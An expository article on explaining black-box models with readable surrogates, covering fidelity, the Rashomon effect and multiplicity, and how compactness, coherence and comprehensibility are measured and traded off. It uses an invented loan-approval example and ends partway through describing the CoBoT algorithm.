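# Choosing among explanations of a model that fit equally well: compactness, coherence and comprehensibility

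## Why several explanations can fit one model equally well

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. A common method is to build a second, simpler model that gives the same outputs and that a person can read from start to finish. Often several simpler models with different contents reproduce the outputs equally well. People then choose among these explanations by other criteria, such as whether an explanation is compact (short), coherent (free of internal conflict, and perhaps in line with what its user already believes) and comprehensible to the person who needs it. Researchers disagree about what these criteria can justify. Some treat them only as a convenience for the user, some treat them as evidence that the explanation is true, and others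 would keep users' preferences out of the choice.

### Black boxes and surrogates

A black box is a model whose outputs a person can observe but whose workings they cannot read. Some models are too large to follow, so a person can have all of a neural network's million weights and still not understand how it works. Other models are black boxes because their owners keep the workings private. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, point out that a commercial clinical model is often available only through an interface that returns predictions.

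A surrogate is a readable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, that someone builds to reproduce the black box's outputs and so explain it. *ReasonX* (2026) gives the recipe in a few lines of code. Train a neural network, record the label it predicts for each case, then fit a decision tree at most three questions deep to those predicted labels in place of the true ones. The tree learns to imitate the network, mistakes included. (Engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast emulator of a slow simulation. An emulator of that kind need not be readable at all, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, make clear.)

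Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the black box. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, write it as

$$\text{fidelity}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,s(x_i)=t(x_i)\,]$$

where $t$ is the black box, $s$ the surrogate and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the cases; the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ. Two limits follow from the formula. Fidelity depends on which cases go into it, and a surrogate that agrees with the black box on one dataset may disagree outside it. It also compares the surrogate with the model and leaves the world out. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates with high fidelity to a neural network that predicted the real outcomes worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

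Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the black box reaches its outputs. The literature uses the word loosely. Liu and Yang use it for closeness of outputs, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reserves "faithful" for surrogates that match the black box on every input in the domain of interest. Both usages concern only outputs, but an explanation can match every output and still be wrong about how the black box reaches them, so the two properties need separate terms.

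### Three explanations of one loan model

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and an auditor has a log of its decisions on 1,000 applicants. Everyone in the log with an income of at least 40 thousand lives in district N, and everyone else lives in district S. The model approved all 600 applicants from N and refused all 400 from S. The auditor considers three surrogates.

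- Rule A: approve if income is at least 40.
- Rule B: approve if district is N.
- List C: twelve rules on debt, age and job length, which mention neither income nor district and happen to pick out the same 600 people.

All three surrogates match all 1,000 logged outputs, so each has a fidelity of 100%. This is multiplicity, the existence of several different surrogates with equal fidelity. But the three have very different implications for the people concerned. Someone from S whom the bank has turned down would conclude from A that a raise would help, from B that only moving house would help, and from C that paying off a debt might help. A regulator might conclude from B that the bank discriminates by neighbourhood.

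Suppose that the model uses only the district. Then B is faithful and A and C are not, but the log can't reveal this because income and district predict the same decision for every applicant in it. Now a new applicant arrives with an income of 55 and an address in S. A predicts approval, B predicts refusal, and the model refuses. This case refutes A, but A's fidelity only falls to 1,000 out of 1,001, or 99.9%, so an auditor who looked only at the percentage would hardly notice.

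C's decision on the newcomer depends on debt, age and job length. An auditor who can submit made-up cases can run a neater test by taking the record of an approved applicant with an income of 55 and changing only the district. C does not use the district, so it still approves the applicant.

| Case | Rule A | Rule B | List C | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 logged applicants from N | approve | approve | approve | approve |
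| 400 logged applicants from S | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Approved applicant with income 55, district changed to S | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |

So one well-chosen observation breaks the tie in the log. Liu and Yang's experiment suggests that this can also work on models trained on real data. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. In some copies, for example, the flaw lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup that held 6 to 13% of the training patients and left every other prediction unchanged. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script the researchers wrote with the kinds of flaw in mind found all 24. But querying has its own risks, since 60% of the problems that the language model reported in checkable form failed the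 pre-specified check against the audited model.

Some ties persist because the auditor has no way to get the observation that would break them. If the bank has retired the model and only the log remains, explanations A, B and C will stay tied permanently, even though a case that would separate them is easy to describe.

A harder problem arises when two surrogates agree on every possible input. For example, rule B gives every possible applicant the same answer as this longer rule: "if income is at least 40, approve those from N; if income is below 40, approve those from N." The two rules still differ, because only the longer one uses income. Similarly, a vote among a hundred decision trees can compute exactly the same function as one very large tree, but by different steps. Such pairs remain tied even under the survey's strict standard, which requires agreement on all inputs.

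Examining a model's internals may not settle these cases. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation and test each one against the network's internals. They found that several circuits (parts of the network) reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms matched the same network. These were toy networks on simple logical tasks, so the result shows only that larger networks might have the same problem.

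### The Rashomon effect

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described a search for the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He printed three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so the variables that seem to matter depend almost entirely on which equation is chosen. In his own experiments, dropping a random 2 to 3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error, and 100 runs of a small neural network from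 random starting points ended in 32 distinct solutions of about equal quality.

Breiman treated nature as the black box. He wanted to learn from his data about the process that had produced them, and he tested a model by comparing its output with nature's on the same case. If the black box is a bank's model instead, the same test measures an explanation's fidelity to that model. Nature is noisy, so Breiman's equations fit the data only about equally well, whereas an explanation can match a deterministic model exactly. An auditor with query access can also run any input through the model, which a statistician can't do with nature.

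Later work has counted the models that fit about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows a collection of the 1,365 best small decision trees for COMPAS, a much-studied dataset on the re-arrest of defendants in the United States. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cut the time and memory for such a search by orders of magnitude with a method that regularly recovers almost the whole set. These trees predict real outcomes, but the same kind of search can find surrogates for a black box if its outputs are used in place of those outcomes.

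Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, defined the standard measures of how much such models disagree. They start from a baseline model and collect every competitor whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than a small tolerance. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change by switching from the baseline to a single competitor. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. On the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets on re-arrest and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

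They also proved that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. The same reasoning applies to surrogates. When two surrogates disagree on a yes-or-no case, one of them must disagree with the black box, so two surrogates of fidelity $F$ can disagree on at most $2(1-F)$ of the cases. At 95% fidelity they can disagree on up to 10% of cases, and at 100% they cannot disagree at all, which is why A, B and C never conflict inside the log.

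Explanations that match a model's logged outputs perfectly can still disagree about the reasons for those outputs, and about outputs outside the log. Marx and colleagues illustrate the disagreement over reasons with two classifiers that give identical predictions on the training data but support opposite conclusions about which of two features matters. They distinguish this from predictive multiplicity, their term for competing models with conflicting predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the disagreement over reasons "decision-basis multiplicity", which covers models that put a case in the same class based on different features.

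### How far equally good surrogates differ

Baltz and colleagues recently studied surrogates themselves to find out whether someone who copies a company's model by querying it ends up with an equivalent product. For each of three prediction tasks on US census survey data, they trained one neural network as the black box and a second as its surrogate. They then produced thousands of variants of the surrogate by randomly switching off 1 to 10% of its units. With one of their two ways of building the surrogate, fidelity stayed above 91% on all three tasks.

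The variants still disagreed about individuals. In the task of predicting whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, with at most 3% of the units off, the variant that differed most from the original surrogate changed the prediction for 8 to 10% of people (the discrepancy), and 20 to 74% of people had their prediction changed by at least one variant (the ambiguity). In the task of predicting whether a person had stayed in the same home for a year, discrepancy was close to zero, but ambiguity was between 40 and 100%. This is possible because each variant changes the prediction for very few people, but thousands of variants change it for different people, and a person counts towards ambiguity if even one variant changes their prediction.

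For someone choosing one surrogate over another, discrepancy is therefore the more conservative figure, but up to 10% of people is still a lot for models with such similar fidelity. The measurement is limited as evidence about explanations because the fidelities were not strictly equal and the surrogates were networks with a thousand hidden units, which nobody could read. It shows that surrogates with high fidelity can give conflicting outputs, but not how much the reasons in two readable surrogates would differ.

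The evidence on differences in content is thinner and more mixed. In Liu and Yang's comparison, a surrogate of 42 terms, fitted by an analyst, accounted for 95.9% of the variation in their models' outputs on average. The language model's surrogates were about three times as long, with a median of 128 terms, and accounted for 97.6%. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared several kinds of emulator for a simulation of residential segregation and found two families whose members ranked the inputs in similar ways, so different surrogates do not always lead to different explanations. The same study concluded that most of its explanations described the emulator and not the simulation, so agreement among surrogates may reflect something the surrogates have in common.

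The auditor with the frozen log is in a harder position than any of these researchers, because all three candidates fit perfectly and there will be no further cases. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) names compactness, coherence and comprehensibility among the grounds for choosing in this position. Compactness would rule out C but would not decide between A and B, which have one condition each. Agreement with what people expect of a lender would probably favour A, since banks are supposed to look at income, but A is wrong about this model. Adding another criterion can also leave more than one candidate. When Marx and colleagues used a standard of fairness between groups to break ties on the COMPAS data, 102 models remained. The auditor still needs to know what may decide between A, B and C, and what the choice would justify believing about the model.

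## What compactness, coherence and comprehensibility mean, and how they are measured

To compare A, B and C on these criteria, the auditor needs a way to measure each one. Two large reviews collect the measures that researchers use. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 and sorts what they measured into twelve properties. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) draws on 362 publications and groups their measures into 41 families, including only measures that a computer can calculate without a user study. Both reviews have a property for compactness and one for coherence with prior beliefs, but neither has a single property for comprehensibility.

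### Counting the size of an explanation

An explanation is compact if it is small. Nauta and colleagues say an explanation should be short and free of redundancy so that it does not overwhelm the reader, whose cognitive capacity is limited. The measure depends on the form of the explanation. Researchers count the rules in a rule list, or the conditions in those rules. They count the nodes or leaves of a decision tree, or the questions on its longest path (its depth). In a list of weighted features, they count the features with nonzero weights. Dembinsky and colleagues also list file size in bytes, which works for any form.

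Rule A is a single condition and list C has twelve rules, so A is smaller on every count. Most comparisons are less one-sided. Suppose each rule in C has two conditions, and another list, D, fits the log equally well with three rules of six conditions each, using nine features in total. Like C, D approves anyone who satisfies at least one rule and refuses everyone else.

| Measure of size | Rule A | List C | List D |
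|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Conditions in total | 1 | 24 | 18 |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Different features | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Bits, naming the feature in each condition | 10 | 240 | 180 |
| Bits, listing the features once at the start | 10 | 204 | 216 |

D has fewer rules and fewer total conditions than C, but C's longest rule is shorter and C uses fewer features. Which one is smaller also depends on which applicant wants an explanation. To explain an approval, the bank can cite one rule, which has two conditions in C and six in D. To explain a refusal, it has to cite a failed condition from every rule, which makes twelve conditions for C and three for D.

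The last two rows give the description length, the number of bits it takes to write an explanation down in a fixed code. This looks more neutral, since it covers rules, conditions and features at once, but the result depends on the code. Suppose that an applicant's record has 16 fields. In one code, each condition takes 4 bits to name a field, 1 bit for the direction ("at least" or "below") and 5 bits for one of 32 thresholds. That is 10 bits per condition, so C takes 240 bits and D takes 180. In the other code, the explanation opens with a list of the fields it uses, at 4 bits each, and every condition then refers to a place on that list. C uses three fields, so a reference takes only 2 bits and the total falls to 204. D uses nine, so a reference still takes 4 bits and the total rises to 216. (Both sums leave out the marks that separate one rule from the next.)

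Trees raise the same difficulty. A tree with eight leaves can be three questions deep, if all its branches are equally long, or seven deep, if each question sends some cases to a leaf and the rest to the next question. By depth, the lopsided tree is more than twice the size of the balanced one. But if each of its questions splits the cases that reach it in half, the average case needs just under two questions, compared with three in the balanced tree. Nauta and colleagues count average path length among the standard measures of size, so a researcher could defend either ranking.

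Comparing what two explanations contain, instead of counting, avoids the choice of units. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) distinguishes simplicity from modesty. An explanation is simpler than another if it has fewer requirements, meaning the concepts or rules it mentions. It is more modest if its requirements are a subset of the other's, so a more modest explanation is always simpler too. Rule B is more modest than the longer rule that gives every applicant the same answer as B but also checks income. Modesty cannot rank A, B and C, because none of them contains another.

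### Trading size against fit

A method that builds explanations has to decide how much fit to give up for a shorter result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote the trade-off as a formula for LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time with a small linear model:

$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g\in G}\,\big[\,L_x(g)+\Omega(g)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the case to explain, $G$ the set of candidate explanations $g$, and $g^{*}$ the one that LIME returns. The loss $L_x(g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the black box $f$ near $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ measures complexity, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. To estimate the loss for a text, LIME makes many variants by deleting random words, runs each variant through the black box, and adds up the squared errors:

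$$L_x(g)=\sum_{z}w_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ records which words remain in the variant $z$, and the weight $w_x(z)$ is larger for variants closer to the original.

Whoever uses the formula must choose the penalty per word, and that choice can change which explanation has the lowest total. In an invented example, the best one-word explanation has a loss of 0.30, the best three-word explanation 0.12 and the best ten-word explanation 0.10. With a penalty of 0.05 per word, the totals are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.60, so the three-word explanation has the lowest total. With a penalty of 0.001 per word, the totals are 0.301, 0.123 and 0.110, so the ten-word explanation does.

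In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues avoided choosing a penalty per word by using a hard limit $K$, with a penalty of zero for up to $K$ words and an infinite penalty above that. With $K=10$, the ten-word explanation again has the best score, although its last seven words reduce the loss by only 0.02, because shorter explanations have the same penalty of zero. They suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant and left other values to future work.

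Müller and colleagues also limit length, but they raise the limit when the fit requires it. Their algorithm starts by allowing each rule three features. If two observations have the same important features, with the same values, but different outputs from the black box, no rule within the limit can tell them apart. The algorithm then raises the limit by one and rebuilds the surrogate from all the stored observations. The limit applies to the number of features in each rule, not the number of rules, so the surrogate can still become very long. If no existing rule covers a new observation or can be extended to cover it, the algorithm adds a rule for that observation alone.

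Other objectives include more of what makes a set of rules hard to read. In 2016 Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec published a method for building interpretable decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. Its objective is a weighted sum that rewards accuracy together with several structural properties. The measures that Dembinsky and colleagues trace to this work show what those properties are:

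- the number of rules, and the number of conditions in each;
- overlap, or how many cases fall under more than one rule, which can be split into overlap between rules with the same verdict and between rules with different verdicts;
- the share of cases that at least one rule covers;
- the share of possible verdicts that appear in at least one rule.

Overlap matters because a reader of an unordered set cannot tell which of two matching rules takes precedence. The two coverage terms penalise sets that leave the reader to guess what happens when no rule applies. A and C are equally incomplete on both terms. Each has rules only for approval, so each covers 600 of the 1,000 applicants and one of the two verdicts.

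Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a measure may stop being a reliable test of an explanation once a method optimises for it. A LIME explanation with $K=10$ never has more than ten words, so its shortness isn't evidence that the method has found something readable.

### Internal coherence and coherence with prior beliefs

An explanation is internally coherent if its parts do not conflict and none of them is there only to account for a single case. Coherence with prior beliefs, which many papers call plausibility, means that the explanation agrees with what its user already believes. These properties are separate, and the explanation that is best on one may not be best on the other.

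Rule A predicted that the model would approve applicant 1,001, the newcomer with an income of 55 and an address in S, but the model refused. The auditor could repair A to read "approve if income is at least 40, except for applicant 1,001". The repaired rule matches all 1,001 outputs and still fits the expectation that a lender looks at income, but the exception is there only to make the rule fit. Rule B needs no exception, but it fits few people's idea of how a bank should lend. B is therefore more internally coherent, while the repaired A is more coherent with prior beliefs.

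Philosophers and psychologists have used the word for more than these two properties. Zukerman groups seven virtues under the heading of coherence:

- the absence of parts added to solve isolated problems;
- the absence of contradictions;
- fit with other warranted beliefs;
- analogy with a familiar mechanism;
- agreement with established practice in a field;
- the power to make an outcome less surprising;
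- restraint in positing new kinds of phenomena.

An explanation's fit with other beliefs has been called "conservatism", "subsumption", "consilience" and "contextual consistency", among other things. "Consilience" has also meant explaining facts from more than one domain. The philosopher Mackonis equates coherence with explanatory power and derives it partly from simplicity, so scoring explanations for both compactness and coherence in his sense counts simplicity twice.

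Zukerman also sorts the virtues using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's distinction between epistemic and pragmatic virtues. Epistemic virtues make a theory valuable for understanding the world, whereas pragmatic virtues are reasons to prefer a theory that have nothing to do with its truth. Zukerman classes freedom from contradiction and fit with other beliefs as epistemic, and the absence of ad hoc parts and the use of analogy as pragmatic. Whether coherence can count as evidence may therefore depend on which of these properties someone means by it.

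The philosopher Paul Thagard, who wrote on how people choose between theories, set out principles of explanatory coherence in 1989. Zukerman summarises them as six requirements. A theory should contain no contradictions, fit other warranted beliefs, name causes that could plausibly produce the evidence, and fit the evidence itself. It is stronger if it is analogous to an established explanation, and it should account for more of the observations than its rivals do. A, B and C match the log equally well and none contradicts itself, so only plausible causes, fit with other beliefs and analogy can separate them. These three requirements probably all favour A.

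Nauta and colleagues restrict coherence to external coherence, and neither review has a separate property for internal coherence. But two of the measures that Dembinsky and colleagues class under size are relevant to it. Overlap between rules with different verdicts reveals direct conflicts. For example, a set that contains "approve if debt is below 10" and "refuse if age is below 25" gives two answers for a 22-year-old with a debt of 5. The number of cases that each rule covers can reveal ad hoc parts, since a rule that covers one case may be just an exception. This count would identify the single-observation rules that Müller and colleagues allow.

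Coherence with prior beliefs needs a record of what people expect. Researchers usually take it from a dataset in which people have marked the features or image regions that ought to matter, and compare the marks with the explanation. A common score is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|E\cap H|}{|E\cup H|}$$

where $E$ is the set of features in the explanation and $H$ the set that people expect. Suppose that loan officers expect income and debt. Rule A has one of these and nothing else, so it scores 1/2. List C has debt together with age and job length, so it scores 1/4. Rule B scores 0, and if the model uses only the district, B is the faithful explanation. Nauta and colleagues make the same point with an image classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow scores badly against an outline of the animal but describes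 this bad classifier correctly.

Under Zukerman's definition, an explanation is still coherent if it points out how a model's output contradicts accepted knowledge. An explanation of the husky classifier could meet that definition by adding that snow is a bad reason, but this would not improve its overlap score. The difference matters because researchers rely heavily on such scores. In the review by Nauta and colleagues, 73 of the papers that introduced an explanation method measured exactly one property, often coherence.

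### Comprehensibility depends on the reader

Comprehensibility is how well a given person can follow and use an explanation, so it can differ from reader to reader. Rule B is clear to a clerk who knows where district N ends but of little use to an applicant who has never seen the bank's map. Ribeiro and colleagues expect that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read small Bayesian networks (diagrams of which quantities depend on which), while lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. They describe $\Omega$ as a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability".

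No calculation on the explanation alone can therefore settle how comprehensible it is, and researchers have to test people. The most direct measure is simulation accuracy, the share of cases in which a person who has seen the explanation correctly predicts the black box's output:

$$\text{simulation accuracy}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\,h(x_j)=t(x_j)\,]$$

where $h(x_j)$ is the person's prediction for case $x_j$ and $t(x_j)$ is the black box's output. Nauta and colleagues call this forward simulatability and list 24 papers that used it.

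Raw accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The bank approved 60% of the applicants in the log, so a person who has seen no explanation and always answers "approve" scores 60% on those cases. Some researchers therefore report the difference in accuracy between people with and without the explanation.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the reader may have misread the surrogate or the surrogate may not match the model. A person who applies rule A perfectly to the newcomer from S answers "approve", and the formula counts this as an error because the model refused. In general, someone who follows a surrogate without a mistake reaches a simulation accuracy equal to the surrogate's fidelity on the test cases. A researcher can distinguish these two causes by also scoring the answers against the surrogate's outputs. Nauta and colleagues class the measure mainly under completeness, with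 the user acting as the surrogate.

Other measures set a different task, and a good result on one of them does not guarantee a good result on the rest.

| Measure | Task for a person who has read rule A | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | Predict the model's decision on a new applicant | Whether the person could have done so without the rule |
| Response time | Make the same prediction against the clock | Whether the quick answer is right |
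| Counterfactual question | Say what change would have led to approval for a refused applicant | Whether the model would respond as the rule implies |
| Stating the rule | Write down how the model decides | Whether the person can apply the rule to a case |
| Self-rating | Rate their own understanding on a scale | Whether they understand it |

The task can change how two explanations compare. Prediction and the counterfactual question are about equally easy with rule A, since both depend on a threshold of 40. With list C, predicting an approval means finding one rule that fits, but advising a refused applicant means comparing how close they came to meeting each of twelve rules. An experiment that tested only prediction could miss much of the difference between A and C.

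Nauta and colleagues describe another test, which they call teaching ability. People study explanations, then try to give the correct answer for new cases without an explanation. This shows whether they have retained something general. But their answers are scored against the true answer rather than the model's output, so someone who has learned a flawed model perfectly will lose marks for its mistakes.

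Ratings are at least as common as simulation tests. The same review lists 27 papers that asked users to rate explanations for qualities such as satisfaction, usefulness or trust. According to the review, such subjective methods usually evaluate coherence. A high rating may mean only that the explanation agrees with what the user expected, so it is weak evidence of comprehension unless the same users also complete a task.

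### Where the two reviews disagree

The reviews differ on what counts as part of an explanation's size. Nauta and colleagues separate the length of an explanation from the complexity of its features. For example, the rule "approve if the credit index is at least 0.7" has only one condition, but a reader who doesn't know how the bank computes the index learns little from it. Dembinsky and colleagues use a single property, parsimony, which covers both the length of an explanation and a measure of how far its features abstract from the details of the input. They treat parsimony as a stand-in for ease of understanding, which they say only studies with people can establish. For similar reasons, they drop two of the properties closest to comprehensibility, namely how the explanation is laid out and whether it suits a particular user's needs.

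Dembinsky and colleagues also define coherence more broadly. In their scheme, plausibility covers both the content of an explanation and whether the method behaves as people would expect, for instance by giving different explanations for different inputs. Nauta and colleagues treat that kind of contrast separately. The reviews also disagree about what agreement between explanation methods shows. Nauta and colleagues hold that it shows only coherence with expectations and nothing about the model, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues count it partly as evidence of faithfulness. The stricter reading seems safer because methods that share an assumption can agree and all be wrong, a caution that Dembinsky and colleagues also report.

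The term "fidelity" can mislead, because Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean faithfulness, whereas Nauta and colleagues use it to mean agreement of outputs.

The disagreement most relevant to ties is over whether models that behave alike should receive the same explanation. Nauta and colleagues require this, as part of consistency, for two models with the same output for every input, at least when the explanation method uses only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the broader expectation that different models should yield the same explanation, because they can reach the same predictions by different reasoning. A method that only queries a model can't distinguish rule B from the longer rule, so it can hardly do better than give both the same explanation, although explanations of how each rule works would have to differ.

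### How the criteria conflict

Rule B and the longer rule also show that compactness and coherence can conflict. The longer rule is less compact, with twice as many rules as B and four conditions instead of one. But it is more coherent with the loan officers' prior beliefs because it mentions income, which they expect. Its overlap with their list is 1/3, compared with 0 for B, even though income never changes a decision.

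Extra length can also be useful. Zukerman describes conservative explanations, which reduce a user's surprise by giving the reason a feature that looks compelling did not decide the outcome. For rule B, this could be a sentence stating that income has no effect once the district is known. Many readers would probably find the longer explanation easier to accept and use. But Zukerman's coherence virtues also include giving no more information than necessary, so even two virtues of coherence can conflict.

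An explanation can be short and easy to follow and still conflict with what its reader believes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This explanation would have received a lower score for coherence, even though its conflict with expectations revealed that the classifier was unreliable.

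Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the scores when they conflict, although weighted sums and harmonic means have been proposed. They suggest a rough order of priority, with faithfulness first and parsimony and plausibility later. Nauta and colleagues accept any trade-off if the designer gives sufficient reasons for it. Under a weighted sum, an auditor who puts enough weight on agreement with the loan officers will choose the longer rule over B, even though the two give every applicant the same decision.

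## The view that usefulness may decide between explanations that fit

An auditor who picks the longer rule over B because loan officers expect to see income is choosing by preference. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen argues that scientists may similarly choose between theories that fit the observations equally well based on usefulness, as long as nobody treats the choice as evidence that the chosen theory is true. Müller and colleagues based their method for explaining black boxes on this view.

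### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is an account of what science aims at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a scientific realist thinks that science aims at a literally true account of the world, including unobservable things such as electrons. A constructive empiricist thinks it aims only for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they say about observable things and events is true. Such a theory may still make true or false claims about electrons, but a scientist can accept the theory without believing those claims.

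Accepting a theory in this sense means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to use it, which involves applying its concepts to new phenomena and betting that it can account for them. An auditor who accepts rule B believes that it matches the model's decisions and relies on it to answer questions about the model, but may stay agnostic about whether the model actually uses the district.

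Scientists also praise theories for being simple, elegant, broad in scope or good at explaining. For van Fraassen these are pragmatic virtues, so they are reasons to use a theory and not reasons to believe it. He has an argument for this in the case of explanation. In a reply to the philosopher Clark Glymour, who held that explanatory power can be a reason for belief, van Fraassen, in *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation*, starts from the principle that adding information to a theory never makes it more likely to be true. He avoids numbers, but in terms of probability the principle is

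$$P(T\wedge U)\le P(T)$$

Let $T$ be the claim that the model approves all applicants from N and nobody else, and $U$ the claim that it does so by reading the district field. Together, $T$ and $U$ explain why the model refused someone from S, which $T$ alone does not, but they can't be more likely than $T$ alone. Van Fraassen argues that a theory usually gains explanatory power by saying more, so the gain is a reason to accept the theory but not an additional reason to believe it.

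This principle shows which of two theories is more likely only when one contains the other. Rules A and B contradict each other about high earners from S, so the principle does not apply to them, and a realist can still argue that simplicity or coherence favours one.

Van Fraassen calls it absurd to expect the world to be simple rather than complicated, unless one starts from an unusual metaphysical or theological view. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article cites an experiment by Tania Lombrozo (2007) in which participants chose between one disease and a combination of two as the cause of a patient's symptoms. Most preferred the single disease until they learned that the combination was ten times as likely. So people can prefer a simpler explanation even when it is less likely, but this doesn't show that simplicity is never a sign of truth.

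Van Fraassen allows people to believe more about a theory than that it is adequate. By his standards, an auditor who believed rule B because it gave the most satisfying picture of the model would not be irrational, though an empiricist would consider that a weak reason.

### Useful to whom, and for what

Whether an explanation is useful depends on the question it answers. Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the context in which someone asks it determines which answers are relevant. Someone who accepts Newton's theory can explain the tides by the moon's gravity, and that is a good answer even though physicists no longer think the theory is strictly true.

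Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) report in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?* that the philosopher Henk de Regt and his co-authors describe scientific understanding as a relation between a vehicle (such as a theory or a model), its target, and the person who wants to understand that target. On de Regt's account, intelligibility is therefore relative to the scientist, and a theory that one scientist can work with may be opaque to another.

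Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson proposed a view of this kind for medical AI, called explanatory pragmatism. They treat explainability as relative to a context, an audience and a purpose, so a developer cannot measure it once and then optimise it for everyone. For example, a doctor deciding whether to overrule a risk score may need to know which test results most affected it, while a patient may want to know what would lower it. Nyrup has since revised the framework with five co-authors. The abstract in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) describes explanation as a goal-directed activity in a particular situation.

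These accounts add detail to what "useful" can mean in van Fraassen's scheme. Rule B is useful to a regulator looking for discrimination by neighbourhood, but much less useful to an applicant who can't move house.

### A scientific theory of a black box

Developers, operators, auditors and customers often ask similar questions about the same model. They usually get each answer from a separate explanation method, and the answers can conflict. Müller and colleagues propose to keep one maintained record of the model instead, which they call a scientific theory of a black box. It has five components:

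- an observation base, which records the black box's inputs and outputs and any further measurements of it;
- a hypothesis class, the family of readable models to which the surrogate must belong;
- algorithms that build the surrogate and revise it when a new observation conflicts with it;
- the surrogate itself, which must agree with every record in the observation base;
- documentation that lets a third party audit, use and maintain all of this.

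The fourth component, their version of empirical adequacy, is all or nothing, so a single mismatch disqualifies a surrogate until someone revises it. When the model refused applicant 1,001, rule A lost only a tenth of a percentage point of fidelity, but it was no longer an acceptable surrogate by this standard.

The standard applies only to recorded observations, so the surrogate is not guaranteed to match the black box on inputs that nobody has tried. Müller and colleagues also do not claim that the black box follows the surrogate's rules. Trust is justified because anyone can check the agreement and the maintainers have committed to restoring it.

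Designers apply user-centred criteria, such as compactness, coherence and comprehensibility, when they choose the hypothesis class, limit the length of the rules or decide what to measure besides outputs. Müller and colleagues ask designers to justify and document their choices, and require that adequacy take precedence whenever it conflicts with a user-centred criterion.

They also separate the record from the explanations people receive. A person questions the record through an interface, a procedure that turns the stored information into an answer. Their demonstration includes three interfaces. One returns the rule that covers a given case, another adds the nearest rule with a different output to show what would have to change, and the third maps all the observations, coloured by the features that mattered for each. This follows van Fraassen's separation of a theory from the explanations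 people draw from it, and it means the surrogate doesn't have to be the text a customer reads.

### How CoBoT builds and repairs a surrogate

The algorithm in their demonstration is the Constructive Box Theoriser, or CoBoT. Its rules are boxes. A box sets a lower and an upper bound on each of a few features and assigns one output to every case within those bounds. CoBoT takes in observations one at a time:

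1. It obtains the black box's output for the new input. It then runs LIME to get a feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to that output. The features with the highest positive scores, at most $k$ of them, form the observation's subspace.
2. If no earlier observation had this subspace, CoBoT starts a new group of boxes for it, with one box that contains only the new observation.
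3. If the group exists but none of its boxes contains the observation, CoBoT creates a single-case box and tries to merge it with others.
4. If a box with the right output already contains the observation, nothing changes.
5. If the box that contains it has the wrong output, CoBoT dissolves that box, gives each observation in it a single-case box, and tries to merge these again.

CoBoT merges the two closest boxes that have the same output, and undoes the merge if the resulting box overlaps another box in the group. It repeats this until no more merges are possible.

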